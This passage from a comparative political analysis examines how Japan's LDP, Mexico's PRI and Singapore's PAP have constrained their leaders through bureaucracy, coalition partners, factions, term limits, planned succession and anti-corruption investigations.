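Japan's civil servants might have restrained the party's leaders when its factions did not. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), Chalmers Johnson argued that bureaucrats ran the country and politicians governed only in name. In his account, officials drafted the laws and steered industry, while politicians kept voters and interest groups from getting in the way.

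Mark Ramseyer and Frances Rosenbluth disagreed in *Japan's Political Marketplace* (1993). They pointed out that LDP leaders could veto whatever a ministry proposed and could damage the careers of officials who displeased them. Officials therefore proposed what the leaders wanted, which on this view is why politicians rarely interfered.

Both accounts predict that ministers will seldom overrule their officials, so the rarity of open conflict can't show which is right. Cases in which an official's duty clashes with a leader's interest are better evidence. Prosecutors arrested a former prime minister in 1976 although his faction was one of the strongest in the country, which is hard to explain if officials always did what they thought the ruling party wanted. But the justice minister can direct the prosecutor-general in an individual case, which limits prosecutors' independence. In 1954, the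 year before the LDP's founding, a minister used this power to prevent the arrest of Eisaku Sato, who later served as prime minister for more than seven years.

In 2014 Shinzo Abe's government created a Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, which gave the prime minister's circle control over about 600 senior appointments. Until then the ministries had largely chosen their own top officials. Abe's decision to make this change suggests that politicians had controlled these careers less fully than Ramseyer and Rosenbluth believed. The bureau also concentrated whatever control politicians had, because officials now had to satisfy one office instead of a ministry and many senior politicians.

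A scandal soon gave critics an example of what they feared. In 2016 the Finance Ministry sold land, at a discount of more than ¥800 million, to a school operator with ties to Abe's wife. Officials later altered 14 documents about the sale. One of them, Toshio Akagi, had objected to the changes, and he took his own life in 2018. Many Japanese described the affair as *sontaku*, which means acting on a superior's unspoken wishes. There is no proof that Abe ordered the discount or the alterations, or that the appointments bureau caused either. But one would expect officials to behave this way if a single office decided their promotions.

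### Komeito

From 1999 the LDP also had to work with Komeito, a coalition partner it couldn't absorb. Komeito is a small party with pacifist principles, and its voters come mainly from Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist organisation. In *Electoral incentives, policy compromise, and coalition durability*, Liff and Maeda (2018) ask why the LDP kept Komeito in government even after regaining its own majority.

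They argue that the LDP needed Komeito's voters more than its seats. The two parties agreed not to run against each other in single-member districts. Komeito ran in a few of them, and in the rest Soka Gakkai's unusually loyal members voted for the LDP candidate. Both parties would have lost seats if the partnership had ended, which gave Komeito influence far beyond its size.

Komeito used it on matters that Abe called his generation's mission. Liff and Maeda find that the party was crucial in frustrating two of his three signature plans: revising the constitution and allowing "full" collective self-defence, which means using force to help an ally under attack. Abe's government legalised collective self-defence in 2015, but only where an attack on the ally threatened Japan's own survival.

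Linda Hasunuma and Axel Klein had concluded in an earlier study that Komeito was too small to have much influence. The disagreement is partly about what Abe would have done without Komeito. He might have moderated both plans anyway, because many voters disliked them. But Liff and Maeda have the stronger argument, because Abe made concessions on his declared priorities even though he had won every national election since his return in 2012. Komeito's motive also matters, because the party answered to supporters who objected to the policy itself, whereas the investors in the Northgate example would have approved the surveillance contract for a higher price.

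### The end of the factions

The factions' way of raising money finally discredited them. They held fund-raising parties and gave each member a number of tickets to sell. In 1999 a veteran politician openly told Park that junior members were encouraged to sell 50 tickets, those in mid-career at least 100 and former ministers more than 200. In 2023 it emerged that some factions had been returning the proceeds above the quota to their members without reporting the money.

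Rival factions had not exposed this, perhaps because several had irregular accounts of their own. The Communist Party's newspaper and a law professor, Hiroshi Kamiwaki, found the gaps by comparing public filings, and Kamiwaki's complaints led Tokyo prosecutors to investigate. They charged accountants and a few lawmakers, but none of the leading figures in Abe's former faction, the largest and most deeply involved. In January 2024 Kishida announced that he would dissolve his own faction, and most of the others followed, leaving only the one led by Taro Aso, a former prime minister.

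Voters punished the party anyway, and under Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, the LDP and Komeito lost their lower-house majority in October 2024 and their upper-house majority in July 2025. Before the second defeat, The Japan Times reported that Ishiba's would-be replacements were setting up study groups and chairing parliamentary leagues to make themselves known, because they could no longer count on factions to gather votes.

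LDP members did not need factions to force Ishiba out. The party's rules allow an early leadership contest if a majority of its Diet members and prefectural branches request one. The party scheduled a count of these requests for 8 September 2025, and Ishiba resigned the day before. This bears on Myerson's dispute with Boix and Svolik about where a council's power comes from. As Myerson would expect, a clear rule let scattered individuals act together without a faction to organise them. But Ishiba had just lost two elections, and it is unclear whether the rule would help against a popular leader.

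### What restrains Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi won the contest to replace Ishiba in October 2025. Komeito left the coalition within days, dissatisfied with the LDP's response to the funding scandal. DW reported that opposition parties were discussing a joint candidate to keep Takaichi from becoming prime minister, but she took office with the support of the right-wing Japan Innovation Party.

In February 2026 Takaichi led the LDP to 316 of the 465 lower-house seats, more than the 310 needed for the two-thirds vote that overrides the upper house. KAS's *Polarisation and the Political Centre in Japan* calls this majority unprecedented. The LDP won it without Komeito's help, so Komeito's threat to leave had been weaker than it once seemed, at least against a popular leader. The new partner is also a different kind of check. Shigeaki Koga, a former trade ministry official, expects it to press the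 "accelerator" on defence policy, according to Xinhua's *What is behind Takaichi's LDP executive, cabinet reshuffles?* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency unsympathetic to Takaichi, but the two parties' similar views on defence are not in dispute.

Critics inside the party went quiet even before the landslide. Adnkronos reported in *Anti-Takaichi LDP Members Remain Low-Key* (2025) that factions had sometimes brought dissidents together, and that without factions they found it harder to act as a group. One new lower-house member feared losing the leadership's support if colleagues saw them as anti-Takaichi. In May 2026, 347 LDP lawmakers, more than 80% of the total, attended the first meeting of a group set up to back the prime minister's policies, Jiji Press reported in *Group Backing PM Takaichi Launched within LDP*. Ishiba and his ally Seiichiro Murakami stayed away. According to Asia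 Times, Murakami compared the meeting to the wartime association into which Japan's parties had dissolved themselves.

Factions have partly re-formed since the election, under other names. Friday magazine notes that the party's governance code bans the old kind but permits policy groups. Ryota Takeda, a former minister, gathered about 20 people in one such group. Like the old factions, it meets weekly and helps with members' campaigns, but it doesn't register as a political organisation. Jiji Press' *Japan LDP Lawmakers Forming Faction-Like Groups* (2026) also describes meetings of former members of Abe's faction. One explanation, from the Asahi newspaper and relayed by FNNews (2026), is that lawmakers avoided factional activity out of embarrassment until Takaichi repeatedly gave jobs to people implicated in the scandal.

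Most of these groups demand less of their members than the old factions did, so they have less leverage. Junichi Ishii, who ran the party's affairs in the upper house, formed the largest of them in April. It had over 40 members, but they could belong to other groups and didn't have to vote together in leadership contests, according to Adnkronos' *LDP’s Ishii Forms Intraparty Group with Over 40 Members* (2026). Ishii was reportedly on poor terms with Takaichi, who replaced him in September.

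Aso has more influence. Jiji Press reported in *LDP's Aso Faction Grows to Record 60 Members* (2026) that his faction grew to a record 60 members after the election, 11 of them new to the lower house. Takaichi has no faction and owed her 2025 victory partly to Aso's. In September she kept Aso as the party's vice president and his brother-in-law as its secretary-general. Xinhua's *Japan PM Takaichi reshuffles ruling party's executive lineup, largely retains key figures* (2026) cites the Asahi's judgment that governing would become difficult if she disregarded him. This is a real constraint on her, but it depends on an 86-year-old man who has used his influence mainly to get posts for his allies.

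The party's disciplinary committee has resisted Takaichi as well. Hiroshige Seko, a leading member of Abe's faction, left the party over the scandal and wants to return. In October 2026 the committee postponed its decision on his return for a second time, apparently against the prime minister's wishes, as the journalist Hiroshi Izumi reported in *高市首相の意向も忖度されず？* ("Not Even Prime Minister Takaichi's Wishes Deferred To?") (泉, 2026). Izumi also points to a power struggle in Seko's home district, so the delay may not simply be the party defending its standards.

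The next scheduled test is the leadership contest in autumn 2027, which Takaichi hopes to win unopposed. Koichi Hagiuda, another prominent figure from Abe's faction, endorsed her a year early. Hung Sheng-fei reports in *為高市早苗明年秋季連任自民黨總裁掃除障礙 原安倍派要角出面力挺* (洪, 2026) that the Sankei newspaper compared him with Toshihiro Nikai, who gave Abe early support in 2018, kept his post and won more cabinet jobs for his faction. Yoshimasa Hayashi, who lost his cabinet post in September, may still run. Japan Today reported in *LDP policy chief avoids leadership race talk as Takaichi rival backs her* that another of Takaichi's former rivals promised in November to support her.

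## Mexico: a new president every six years under the PRI

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) changed its leader on a timetable, whereas leaders of Japan's LDP often fell because their rivals combined against them. Under this name and two earlier ones, the PRI won every presidential election from 1929 until 2000, held a majority in Congress until 1997 and won every governorship until 1989, as Kenneth Greene records in *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007). From 1934, eleven presidents in a row each served a single full six-year term.

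### A pact among armed men

The rule against re-election came out of the Mexican Revolution, which began in 1910 as a revolt against Porfirio Díaz after more than thirty years of his rule. The 1917 constitution barred presidents from a second term. But after two of the winning generals, Álvaro Obregón and then Plutarco Elías Calles, had held the presidency, Congress changed the constitution so that Obregón could return. He won the 1928 election, but a Catholic militant shot him dead before he took office.

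The murder left no agreed successor in a country where generals and regional bosses commanded their own troops. Calles, the outgoing president, promised not to stay on. In 1929 he brought the bosses and many small regional parties into one national party. Magaloni (2006), in *Voting for Autocracy*, calls this a collusive agreement that let politicians divide the rewards of power and kept any one of them from taking everything. According to LASA Forum's *Revolution and Democratic Pluralism in Mexico*, a boss who joined got help controlling his region, a chance at a career in national politics and access to profitable business.

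At first the agreement did not restrain Calles himself. Three presidents held office between 1928 and 1934, and he directed all of them from behind the scenes. A ban on re-election could not stop him, because he governed without being president.

Calles expected the same obedience from Lázaro Cárdenas, who took office in 1934. In June 1935 he publicly attacked the new president for tolerating strikes. In response, Cárdenas dismissed the cabinet, which was full of Calles's allies, and then replaced hostile generals and governors. He could do this because he had won over unions and peasants, who owed Calles nothing. In April 1936 he put Calles on a plane to the United States.

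Cárdenas then gave his own supporters a permanent place in the party. By 1938 it had separate sections for peasants, workers, the lower middle class and the army, and these sections pushed the regional bosses aside. Under the later convention, a president could choose his successor on condition that he gave up power when he left office. Americas Quarterly's *In Mexico, the Presidential “Dedazo” Is Weaker Than It Seems* (2024) traces this convention to the exile of Calles.

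### The bargain over the succession

Mexicans called the president's choice of successor the *dedazo*, or pointing of the finger. He usually chose a member of his cabinet, so ministers spent years competing for his favour. He had reason to let several of them believe they were still in the running, since a powerful minister who knew he had lost might start plotting. Once the president had named the candidate, the losers declared their support. The candidate won the election, the old president withdrew from politics, and the new one had a fresh set of posts to hand out. A loser who had behaved well could hope to get one of these posts, or to be chosen as the candidate six years later.

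The outgoing president was not completely free to choose his successor. Cárdenas preferred Francisco Múgica, a committed left-winger, but business interests, conservatives and state governors wanted someone safer, and he settled on Manuel Ávila Camacho. Americas Quarterly argues that later presidents also often passed over their first choice.

### Why the losers waited

Boix and Svolik's formula gives the fraction of allies who must defect to bring down a ruler. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, asks whether an individual ally would want to defect.

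In Magaloni's model, a potential rival can stay loyal or build a conspiracy. A loyal ally can't overthrow the ruler, so the ruler gains nothing by paying for loyalty. Loyal allies therefore get nothing, which gives them a reason to conspire. Paying a strong conspirator doesn't help the ruler either, because the conspirator can take the money and rebel anyway.

As an invented example, suppose the presidency is worth 30 units per term and people value each term at 70% of the one before. Holding the office permanently is then worth 30/(1 − 0.7) = 100 units. Building a conspiracy takes 10 units, carrying it out takes 10 more, and it has a 30% chance of success. Its expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, more than the zero a loyal ally receives.

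A party can make loyalty worth more if the party controls the lesser posts, instead of the ruler, and if people expect it to last. Let $n$ be the chance of getting a post in any future term, $o$ the value of the first post, $\pi$ the rate at which posts improve over a career, and $\delta$ the value of the next term relative to this one. Someone who has no post now can expect loyalty to be worth

$$\frac{\delta\, n\, o}{1 - \delta(1+\pi)},$$

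provided that $\delta(1+\pi)$ is below 1. If the first post is worth 10 units, posts improve by 10% a term and the chance of getting one is 50%, this comes to about 15 units, and the ally stays loyal. If the chance is only 30%, it comes to about 9, and conspiring is slightly better.

Ruling out re-election makes the conspiracy less attractive. If whoever seizes the presidency must also leave after one term, the prize falls from 100 units to 30. The conspiracy then has an expected value of −11, so even an ally with no hope of a post would do better to stay quiet.

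This works only if people expect the rule to bind the next president too. Without that expectation, leaders can easily repeal a term limit, as China's did in 2018. Magaloni credits Calles with making the promise believable by agreeing not to run again, but his hold over the next three presidents suggests that it became fully believable only after Cárdenas expelled him. Obregón's murder probably helped too. In Magaloni's account, it gave politicians a shared signal for rebelling against anyone who tried to stay. Around 1950, supporters of President Miguel Alemán floated the idea of a second term. Former presidents, including Cárdenas, opposed it, and Alemán left in 1952.

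Elections also gave insiders a way to leave the party. A senior politician whom the president had treated badly could run against the party's candidate, which was much safer than an armed revolt. According to Magaloni, this threat forced presidents to share more than they would have in a one-party state. It also gave the party a reason to win by enormous margins, because after a huge victory its own politicians could expect to fail if they left.

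For evidence on how long such arrangements last, Magaloni compares the world's autocracies between 1950 and 2000:

| Type of regime | Still in place after 10 years | Time until half had ended |
|---|---|---|
| One party holding every seat in the legislature | 95% | About 30 years |
| Ruling party with some opposition in the legislature, like the PRI | Close to 75% | About 20 years |
| Military | Under 10% | 5 years |

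The differences look smaller in the same article's year-to-year figures. In an average year, 95% of one-party regimes survived, compared with 93% of regimes whose ruling party allowed some opposition and 90% of military regimes. If those rates stayed constant, roughly 60%, 50% and 33% would last ten years. The order of the three types is therefore more certain than the size of the gaps between them. The figures are also better evidence that ruling parties prolong a regime than that rotating its leaders does. Most ruling parties that allowed opposition kept re-electing the same president, so the claim that rotation itself prolonged the PRI's rule depends mainly on Mexico's history.

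### Nearly unlimited power for six years

Mexico formally had an independent Congress, independent courts and self-governing states, but *Political Sources of Presidencialismo in Mexico* (Weldon 1997) describes a president who initiated almost all legislation, named most of his party's candidates for Congress and could have governors, mayors and legislators removed. Supreme Court justices had tenure for life, yet incoming presidents in the 1950s and 1960s appointed between 36% and 72% of the court. Miguel de la Madrid, president from 1982 to 1988, changed 66 provisions of the constitution.

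Weldon traced this power to four conditions, which Zúñiga Trejo (2019), in *El nuevo equilibrio de poderes*, lists as follows:

- The constitution establishes a presidential system.
- The president's party has a majority in Congress, which political scientists call unified government.
- The party's members in both chambers vote as their leaders tell them.
- The president is the party's real leader.

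The president needed all of these at once. While Calles led the party, legislators obeyed him rather than the president, so their obedience did little for the president. Once Cárdenas had driven Calles out, the president also led the party.

The ban on re-election strengthened party discipline because from 1933 it also barred members of Congress from serving consecutive terms. A deputy who wanted another job after three years had to get it through the party, and so in effect from the president, while voters had no way to reward a deputy for defying him. The ban limited how long a president could rule, but it also made the legislators who might have restrained him more dependent on him.

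Later presidents' dealings with governors show how much a president's power depended on leading the party. *The PRI's Choice* (Brinegar, Morgenstern and Nielson, 2006) reports that Carlos Salinas, president from 1988 to 1994, removed or reassigned 19 of the 31 governors. His successor, Ernesto Zedillo, spoke of keeping a "healthy" distance from the party and could not remove two governors who defied him.

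### What rotation did for outsiders

Rotation removed leaders more reliably than factional rivalry did in Japan. After 1936, no former president controlled his successors as Calles had, and nobody became president for life. Rotation gave governors and interest groups some influence over the succession, but otherwise it blocked few decisions, and it did even less for people outside the party.

In 1968 students in Mexico City protested against police violence and demanded political freedoms. On 2 October, ten days before the Olympic Games opened in the city, soldiers and plain-clothes gunmen fired on a rally in the Tlatelolco district. They killed at least several dozen people, and by some estimates hundreds. Luis Echeverría, the interior minister, was responsible for internal security at the time. The next year President Gustavo Díaz Ordaz chose him as the party's candidate for president.

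Under Echeverría and his successor, José López Portillo, the army and the secret police tortured and killed members of small guerrilla groups in the 1970s. Hundreds of people disappeared. A change of president did not bring an investigation. The bargain over the succession may have made one less likely, because each president owed his job to his predecessor and would soon need protection from his own successor. Prosecutors charged Echeverría with genocide only after the PRI had lost power, and the courts eventually dropped the case.

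Magaloni points out that the PRI was less brutal than the military governments elsewhere in Latin America, but rotating presidents is probably not the main reason. The party usually tried to buy off its critics first and, as LASA Forum describes, turned to open violence when that failed. It could also punish people without violence. Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast's *Tragic Brilliance* (2003) argues that the party kept the votes of people who disliked it by credibly threatening to punish any locality that elected the opposition, and finds support for this in data on Mexican municipalities.

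Electoral fraud also continued from one president to the next, although the PRI seldom needed it to win before the debt crisis of 1982. The opposition had no candidate in much of the countryside, and fraud served mostly to make the PRI's victories look bigger.

### Why leaving rarely paid

Four prominent insiders ran against the party's candidate after failing to get the nomination or concluding they had no chance. In 1940 General Juan Andreu Almazán received about 6% of the vote in the official count. Ezequiel Padilla, a former foreign minister, received 19% in 1946, and General Miguel Henríquez Guzmán received 16% in 1952. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of the former president, did much better in 1988. The early figures are unreliable, especially those for 1940, when people were shot dead during the election. Almazán's supporters expected him to lead a revolt, but he went abroad and gave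 up his claim.

The government made each new challenge harder. Navarro's *Political Intelligence and the Creation of Modern Mexico, 1938–1954* portrays a regime that its leaders kept rebuilding, mainly to prevent violence over these elections. A 1946 law put the central government in charge of elections and required every party to have at least 30,000 members. Soledad Loaeza regards this reform as the foundation of authoritarian rule in the second half of the century. Henríquez's campaign drew many people into politics, but Elisa Servín finds that it ultimately strengthened authoritarian practices. In 1954 the government cancelled his party's registration and raised the minimum to 75,000 members. No insider of similar standing broke away for the next three decades.

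The PRI's leaders also gave politicians good reasons to stay in the party. In *Breaking out is Hard to Do*, Langston (2002) compares the breaks of 1940, 1952 and 1988 with one that did not happen in 1999, and argues that the system depended on mutual incentives to remain loyal.

The largest incentive was access to the state's money. Greene (2007), in *Creating Competition*, identifies five illicit sources that ruling parties like the PRI could draw on:

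- the budgets of state-owned companies
- secret items in the public budget
- government jobs for supporters
- kickbacks and donations from businesses that wanted protection
- the government's own offices, vehicles and staff

Anyone who mainly wanted a political career therefore joined the ruling party. The opposition attracted people who disliked the government's policies enough to accept years of defeat, and their strong views put off most voters. In 1994, after a long economic crisis, 43% of the voters who judged the PRI's economic record most harshly still planned to vote for it.

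By 1987 loyalty had become less rewarding. The crisis had left the government with less to hand out, and a group of economists had taken over the party's leadership. In the model's terms, both the chance of a post and its value had fallen for politicians outside this group. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas and his allies demanded a more open way of choosing the presidential candidate, and they broke with the party after De la Madrid chose Salinas, one of the economists.

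On election night in 1988, officials announced that the new computer system for counting votes had failed. The final result gave Salinas 50.7% and Cárdenas 32.5%. Magaloni thinks de la Madrid's memoirs leave no doubt that the party committed fraud, but nobody can establish whether Cárdenas would have won an honest count. The party may have cheated only to get past 50%, because that gave it enough of the new deputies to ratify the election on its own.

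Splits like these brought outsiders some benefit. Atilano Robles (2022), in *¿Amigos por siempre?*, compared Mexico's states between 1989 and 2000 and found that splits in a state's PRI led to higher social spending there, probably because the party wanted to stop voters from following the defectors. The spending did not protect people from the police or ensure that their votes were counted fairly.

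### The defeat of 2000

In 1996 the PRI's legislators passed the electoral reform that cost them their majority. The reform made the body that ran elections independent of the government, gave the opposition much more time on radio and television, and provided all parties with $264 million in public campaign money, five times what they claimed to have spent in 1994.

Brinegar and colleagues explain the vote as the result of bargaining between Zedillo and the party's hard-liners. The party had relied on a secret presidential fund, and Zedillo privately told its leaders to prepare to do without it, so they needed public money. They also feared that if they resisted too much, he would pass a stronger reform with opposition votes. The hard-liners won some changes. They raised the share of the money that depended on past election results from 60% to 70%, which favoured the PRI, and they kept Mexicans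 living abroad from voting in 2000. The party still fell 12 seats short of a majority in the lower house in 1997.

The PRI had also lost some of its usual resources. Greene (2010), in *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance*, finds across several countries that dominant parties lose when privatisation cuts off their access to state money. Mexico had more than a thousand state-owned enterprises in 1982 and sold or closed most of them over the following decade.

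Vicente Fox, of the conservative National Action Party, won the presidency in July 2000, and Zedillo recognised the result on television the same night. Independent officials ran the count, so stealing the election would have been harder and more obvious than in 1988. This mattered more than rotation, which may have made it easier for Zedillo to accept the result because he had to leave office whoever won. De la Madrid was also about to leave office in 1988, and his party still cheated.

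Defeat also threatened the PRI less than it once would have. The party kept its public funding, most of the governorships and more seats in Congress than any other party. It returned to the presidency in 2012, a recovery that Langston examines in *Democratization and authoritarian party survival* (2017).

### Morena

The conditions that Weldon identified returned with Morena, the party of Andrés Manuel López Obrador. After the 2018 election his coalition controlled 313 of the 500 deputies and 70 of the 128 senators, according to Greene and Sánchez-Talanquer (2018), in *Latin America's Shifting Politics*. Zúñiga Trejo warned a year later that this could again concentrate power in the presidency. LASA Forum has since described Morena as reviving the old PRI's control of state resources, broad alliances and self-serving changes to the rules, while still facing formally competitive elections.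 López Obrador left on schedule in 2024. He never openly endorsed a successor, but his supporters understood that he preferred Claudia Sheinbaum, who won the party's internal contest and then the presidency. That September the coalition's enlarged majority passed a constitutional reform under which voters elect all federal judges, including Supreme Court justices. Morena's leaders argued that the existing judges were corrupt and answered to nobody. Only about 13% of voters took part in the first judicial election, in June 2025. The presidency and Congress, both of which Morena controlled, had selected most of the candidates. Congress has also voted to restore the ban on consecutive terms for its members from 2030, which would make them depend more on party leaders for their next job.

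## Singapore: a disciplined party and its anti-corruption officials

Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959 without the open factions of Japan's LDP or the fixed terms of Mexico's presidents. According to an essay in Jom, a Singapore magazine, the party has held at least 90% of the elected seats in Parliament for about sixty years. Its leaders say it restrains itself by picking its politicians carefully, planning each change of leader and letting professional officials investigate anyone, including ministers.

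### How the leaders secured the party

The early PAP was an alliance between English-educated moderates around Lee Kuan Yew and a left wing with strong support in the trade unions. At the party conference of August 1957, the left won 6 of the 12 seats on the central executive committee, according to *4th August 1957: Left Wing Coup At the PAP Party Conference*. Lee and his ally Toh Chin Chye stood down. Later that month, the colony's government, led by a rival party, arrested five members of the new committee, and the moderates regained control. According to *22nd August 1957: The Removal Of Obstacles Within the PAP*, from a website devoted to the left-winger James Puthucheary, the chief minister later boasted of having helped Lee by making the arrests.

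Lee's group then changed the party's rules so that only cadres, members selected by the executive, could vote for the executive. Lee compared this to the Catholic Church, in which popes appoint the cardinals who elect the next pope. Geopolitical Monitor reports that a would-be cadre needs a recommendation from a member of Parliament and then has several interviews with a committee that includes ministers. There may be up to 1,000 cadres, who vote every two years. The party has never published a list of them, and Country Studies estimates that they made up no more than 2% of its members in 1989.

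Anyone who wants to replace the leaders from inside therefore needs the votes of people whom those leaders approved. But dissidents could still leave. In 1961, after a quarrel over a proposed merger with Malaya, 13 PAP legislators broke away and helped form a new party, the Barisan Sosialis. Most of the PAP's branch committees and paid organisers went with them.

In February 1963 the police detained more than a hundred people without trial, including Lim Chin Siong, the new party's most popular leader. A security council that also included Britain and Malaya had approved the operation. The government said the detainees belonged to a communist conspiracy. The historian PJ Thum argues that the main purpose was to remove political opponents, but other historians still defend the official account. The PAP won the election that September with 47% of the vote. Some of the detainees spent more than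 fifteen years in custody.

*Intra-Party Dynamics in the People's Action Party* argues that the closed party structure has prevented any major split since independence in 1965. The structure can't be the whole explanation, because the party's worst split came four years after it was adopted, and the rebels lost only after the police had detained many of their leaders. In *Ordering Power* (2010), the political scientist Dan Slater argued instead that business owners, officials and the middle class accepted a strong ruling party because the strikes and riots of the 1950s and 1960s had frightened them. That may explain why the elite first united, but it is less convincing for later decades, when few Singaporeans feared a revolution.

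Money and careers probably matter more now. A new minister earns about S$1.1 million a year, and leaving the party has rarely led to power. *Minimal Factionalism in Singapore's People's Action Party* lists the defection of Tan Cheng Bock, a former member of Parliament, among the recent challenges to the PAP's unity. He lost the 2011 presidential election by less than 0.4 percentage points and later founded the Progress Singapore Party, which has never won a constituency.

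### Choosing the next prime minister

Singapore has no term limit for prime ministers and, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Enter Stage Right*, no rulebook for replacing them. A small group decides the succession in private and announces the result.

| Year | New prime minister | Who chose | What the former leader kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Goh Chok Tong | The younger ministers | Lee Kuan Yew led the party until 1992 and stayed in the cabinet until 2011 |
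| 2004 | Lee Hsien Loong, Lee Kuan Yew's son | The ministers, with the endorsement of the party's members of Parliament | Goh stayed in the cabinet until 2011 |
| 2024 | Lawrence Wong | Ministers, the Speaker of Parliament and the trade unions' leader | Lee Hsien Loong led the party until December 2024 and stayed in the cabinet |

Ong Teng Cheong, one of the four candidates to succeed Lee Kuan Yew, described the first handover in an interview that The Online Citizen's *I Had a Job to Do* (2009) reprinted. Lee's first choice was Tony Tan, and his second was Goh. Lee ranked Ong third because of Ong's English, and ruled out the fourth candidate because he thought Singapore was not ready for an Indian prime minister. But he left the decision to the younger ministers. Tan and Ong both declined, and Goh accepted on condition that they stay to help him. When Lee offered to hand over in 1988, Goh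 asked for two more years.

Ong's colleagues had more say than most Mexican ministers did when a president named his successor. But Lee had recruited the people who made the choice. Ong entered politics because Lee asked him to, and Lee later made him a minister.

Lee also stayed in government after stepping down as prime minister, whereas Mexican presidents had to withdraw. In 1988 he told Singaporeans that he would get up even from his grave if he felt something was going wrong. From his seat in the cabinet he could restrain Goh, or at least warn him, but his presence made it harder for any successor to undo what he had done. Lee chaired GIC, the fund that invests much of the country's reserves, until 2011. Lee Hsien Loong then took over the post and kept it when he stepped down as prime minister.

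The first plan for the third handover failed. The younger ministers chose Heng Swee Keat in 2018, but the party's vote share fell 8.7 percentage points in the 2020 election. East Asia Forum's *No plan B for Singapore's leadership succession* notes that when Lee Hsien Loong went on leave that Christmas, he did not put Heng in charge. Heng withdrew in April 2021, citing his age. A retired minister then interviewed 19 senior figures one by one, without asking Lee whom he preferred, and 15 of them named Wong.

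No losing candidate led a revolt after any of these contests. Tan (2014), in *Institutionalized Succession and Hegemonic Party Cohesion in Singapore*, notes that researchers regard internal splits and leadership succession as the two most likely reasons for a single party to break down, apart from outside shocks. Planned handovers therefore help the PAP stay in power. They have done less to limit individual leaders, since Lee Kuan Yew governed for 31 years and his son for almost 20.

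### Investigating ministers

The Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau (CPIB), which the British founded in 1952, reports directly to the prime minister. The prime minister can protect it from other ministers, but could also protect a friend from investigation or suppress an inquiry into his own conduct.

Since 1991, the constitution has given the anti-corruption bureau a way to investigate over the prime minister's objection. Chan Chun Sing, the minister in charge of the public service, explained it to Parliament in *Minister Chan Chun Sing on the CPIB case* (2023). The bureau does not need the prime minister's consent to investigate, but if the prime minister refuses consent, its director can proceed with the president's permission. The president must also agree to the director's appointment or removal. *Appointment of Director Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau (Aug 2024)* (2024),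 from the Prime Minister's Office, records one such agreement. To seek the president's permission to investigate, a director would have to defy the prime minister who had proposed them for the job. Chan said that no prime minister had ever impeded the bureau, so nobody knows how well this route would work.

The bureau's best-known case began in April 1984, when an anonymous source sent it a copy of a sworn statement about suspicious payments by a property company. *Combating corruption in Singapore* (Quah, 2020) describes what followed. In November 1986 a middleman told investigators that he had passed S$500,000 to Teh Cheang Wan, the minister for national development, to save the company's land from compulsory purchase. The middleman admitted to a second payment of the same size over a sale of state land. The bureau informed Lee Kuan Yew, who told it to continue discreetly and said that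 Teh must face prosecution if he had taken bribes. A week later the bureau asked to question Teh openly, and Lee agreed the next day.

Investigators questioned Teh for 16 hours on 2 and 3 December. He denied taking bribes but offered to hand over S$800,000, the amount he had allegedly kept. Joshua Lee (2023) reports in *37 years ago, Lee Kuan Yew's Cabinet minister was investigated by CPIB* that the offer depended on Teh not facing charges. The bureau recommended prosecution on 11 December, and Teh took his own life three days later. No court tried the case, but a commission of inquiry found that he had accepted both bribes and that no other minister or official was involved.

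Quah sees the case as proof that the government does not cover up scandals, and Lee's conduct supports this, since Lee could have let a long-serving colleague repay the money and retire. But the commission also found that Teh had ignored procedures and overruled his own officials to help the two businesses. Those officials could not stop him in 1981 and 1982. Punishment became possible only years later, after a quarrel inside one of the companies led to the sworn statement.

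The next investigation to end a minister's career came in 2023. While looking into another matter that May, the bureau found the passenger list of a private jet belonging to Ong Beng Seng, a hotel owner whose company ran Singapore's Formula One race. The transport minister, S. Iswaran, had flown on it to Qatar as Ong's guest. He also chaired the government committee that oversaw the race. According to *Ministerial Statement by PM Lee Hsien Loong on the CPIB investigation* (2023), the bureau alerted Lee on 29 May, asked for his agreement to a formal investigation on 5 July, received it the next day, and arrested Iswaran on 11 July.

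Prosecutors brought 35 charges against Iswaran. The sentencing judgment, *Public Prosecutor v S Iswaran* (Hoong, 2024), lists about S$384,000 in benefits from Ong and S$19,000 from a building contractor, including race tickets, whisky and a folding bicycle. After Iswaran learnt that the bureau had the passenger list, he paid S$5,700 for his flight home, which counted as obstructing justice because it made an investigation less likely.

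Two of the charges originally accused Iswaran of corruptly taking benefits in return for advancing Ong's business. On the day the trial was due to start, prosecutors replaced these with charges that he had accepted valuable things from someone with whom he had official dealings. Prosecutors thought the original charges would be hard to prove because both men had an interest in denying a corrupt bargain, according to Chua (2024) in *After Iswaran's conviction, AGC says it will make decision*. When an opposition member questioned the change, Chan replied that the new offence was still corruption but did not require proof of an exchange (Mothership, 2024). Iswaran pleaded guilty to five charges. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, nearly double what the prosecution had requested (Chia, 2024, *Why was Iswaran handed a one-year jail sentence*).

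The Iswaran case is stronger evidence of the bureau's independence than the Teh case, because the bureau found the lead itself and no complaint or public scandal forced it to act. It also investigated a minister whose disgrace was sure to embarrass the party shortly before a change of leader.

Other evidence about the officials is less favorable. Edwin Yeo, a branch head at the bureau, stole S$1.76 million over four years and received a medal from the Prime Minister's Office during that time. When the bureau discovered the thefts in 2012, it passed the case to the police to avoid investigating itself. Chan also told Parliament that civil servants can report wrongdoing in confidence to the heads of their ministries, but that no such report led to a referral to the bureau between 2020 and 2022. The lack of referrals could mean that there was nothing serious to report or that officials don't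 trust the channel.

### The president and the reserves

Singapore's president was originally a figurehead chosen by Parliament. In 1991 the PAP changed the constitution so that voters would elect the president, who could veto key public appointments and the spending of reserves saved by earlier governments. Lee Kuan Yew had proposed this in the early 1980s. He worried about what another party might do with the reserves if it won power in a "freak" election, so the check was aimed at least partly at the PAP's opponents.

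Ong Teng Cheong, a deputy prime minister, won the first presidential election in 1993 with the party's backing. Strict eligibility rules had kept out J.B. Jeyaretnam, a well-known opposition politician. Ong took the job more seriously than many people expected. He asked for a full account of what he was supposed to protect, and said later that the answer took three years. The list of state property was still incomplete when it arrived. His staff consisted of one administrator and two part-time auditors. He also learned from a newspaper that the government planned to sell the state savings bank, whose reserves he was supposed to guard.

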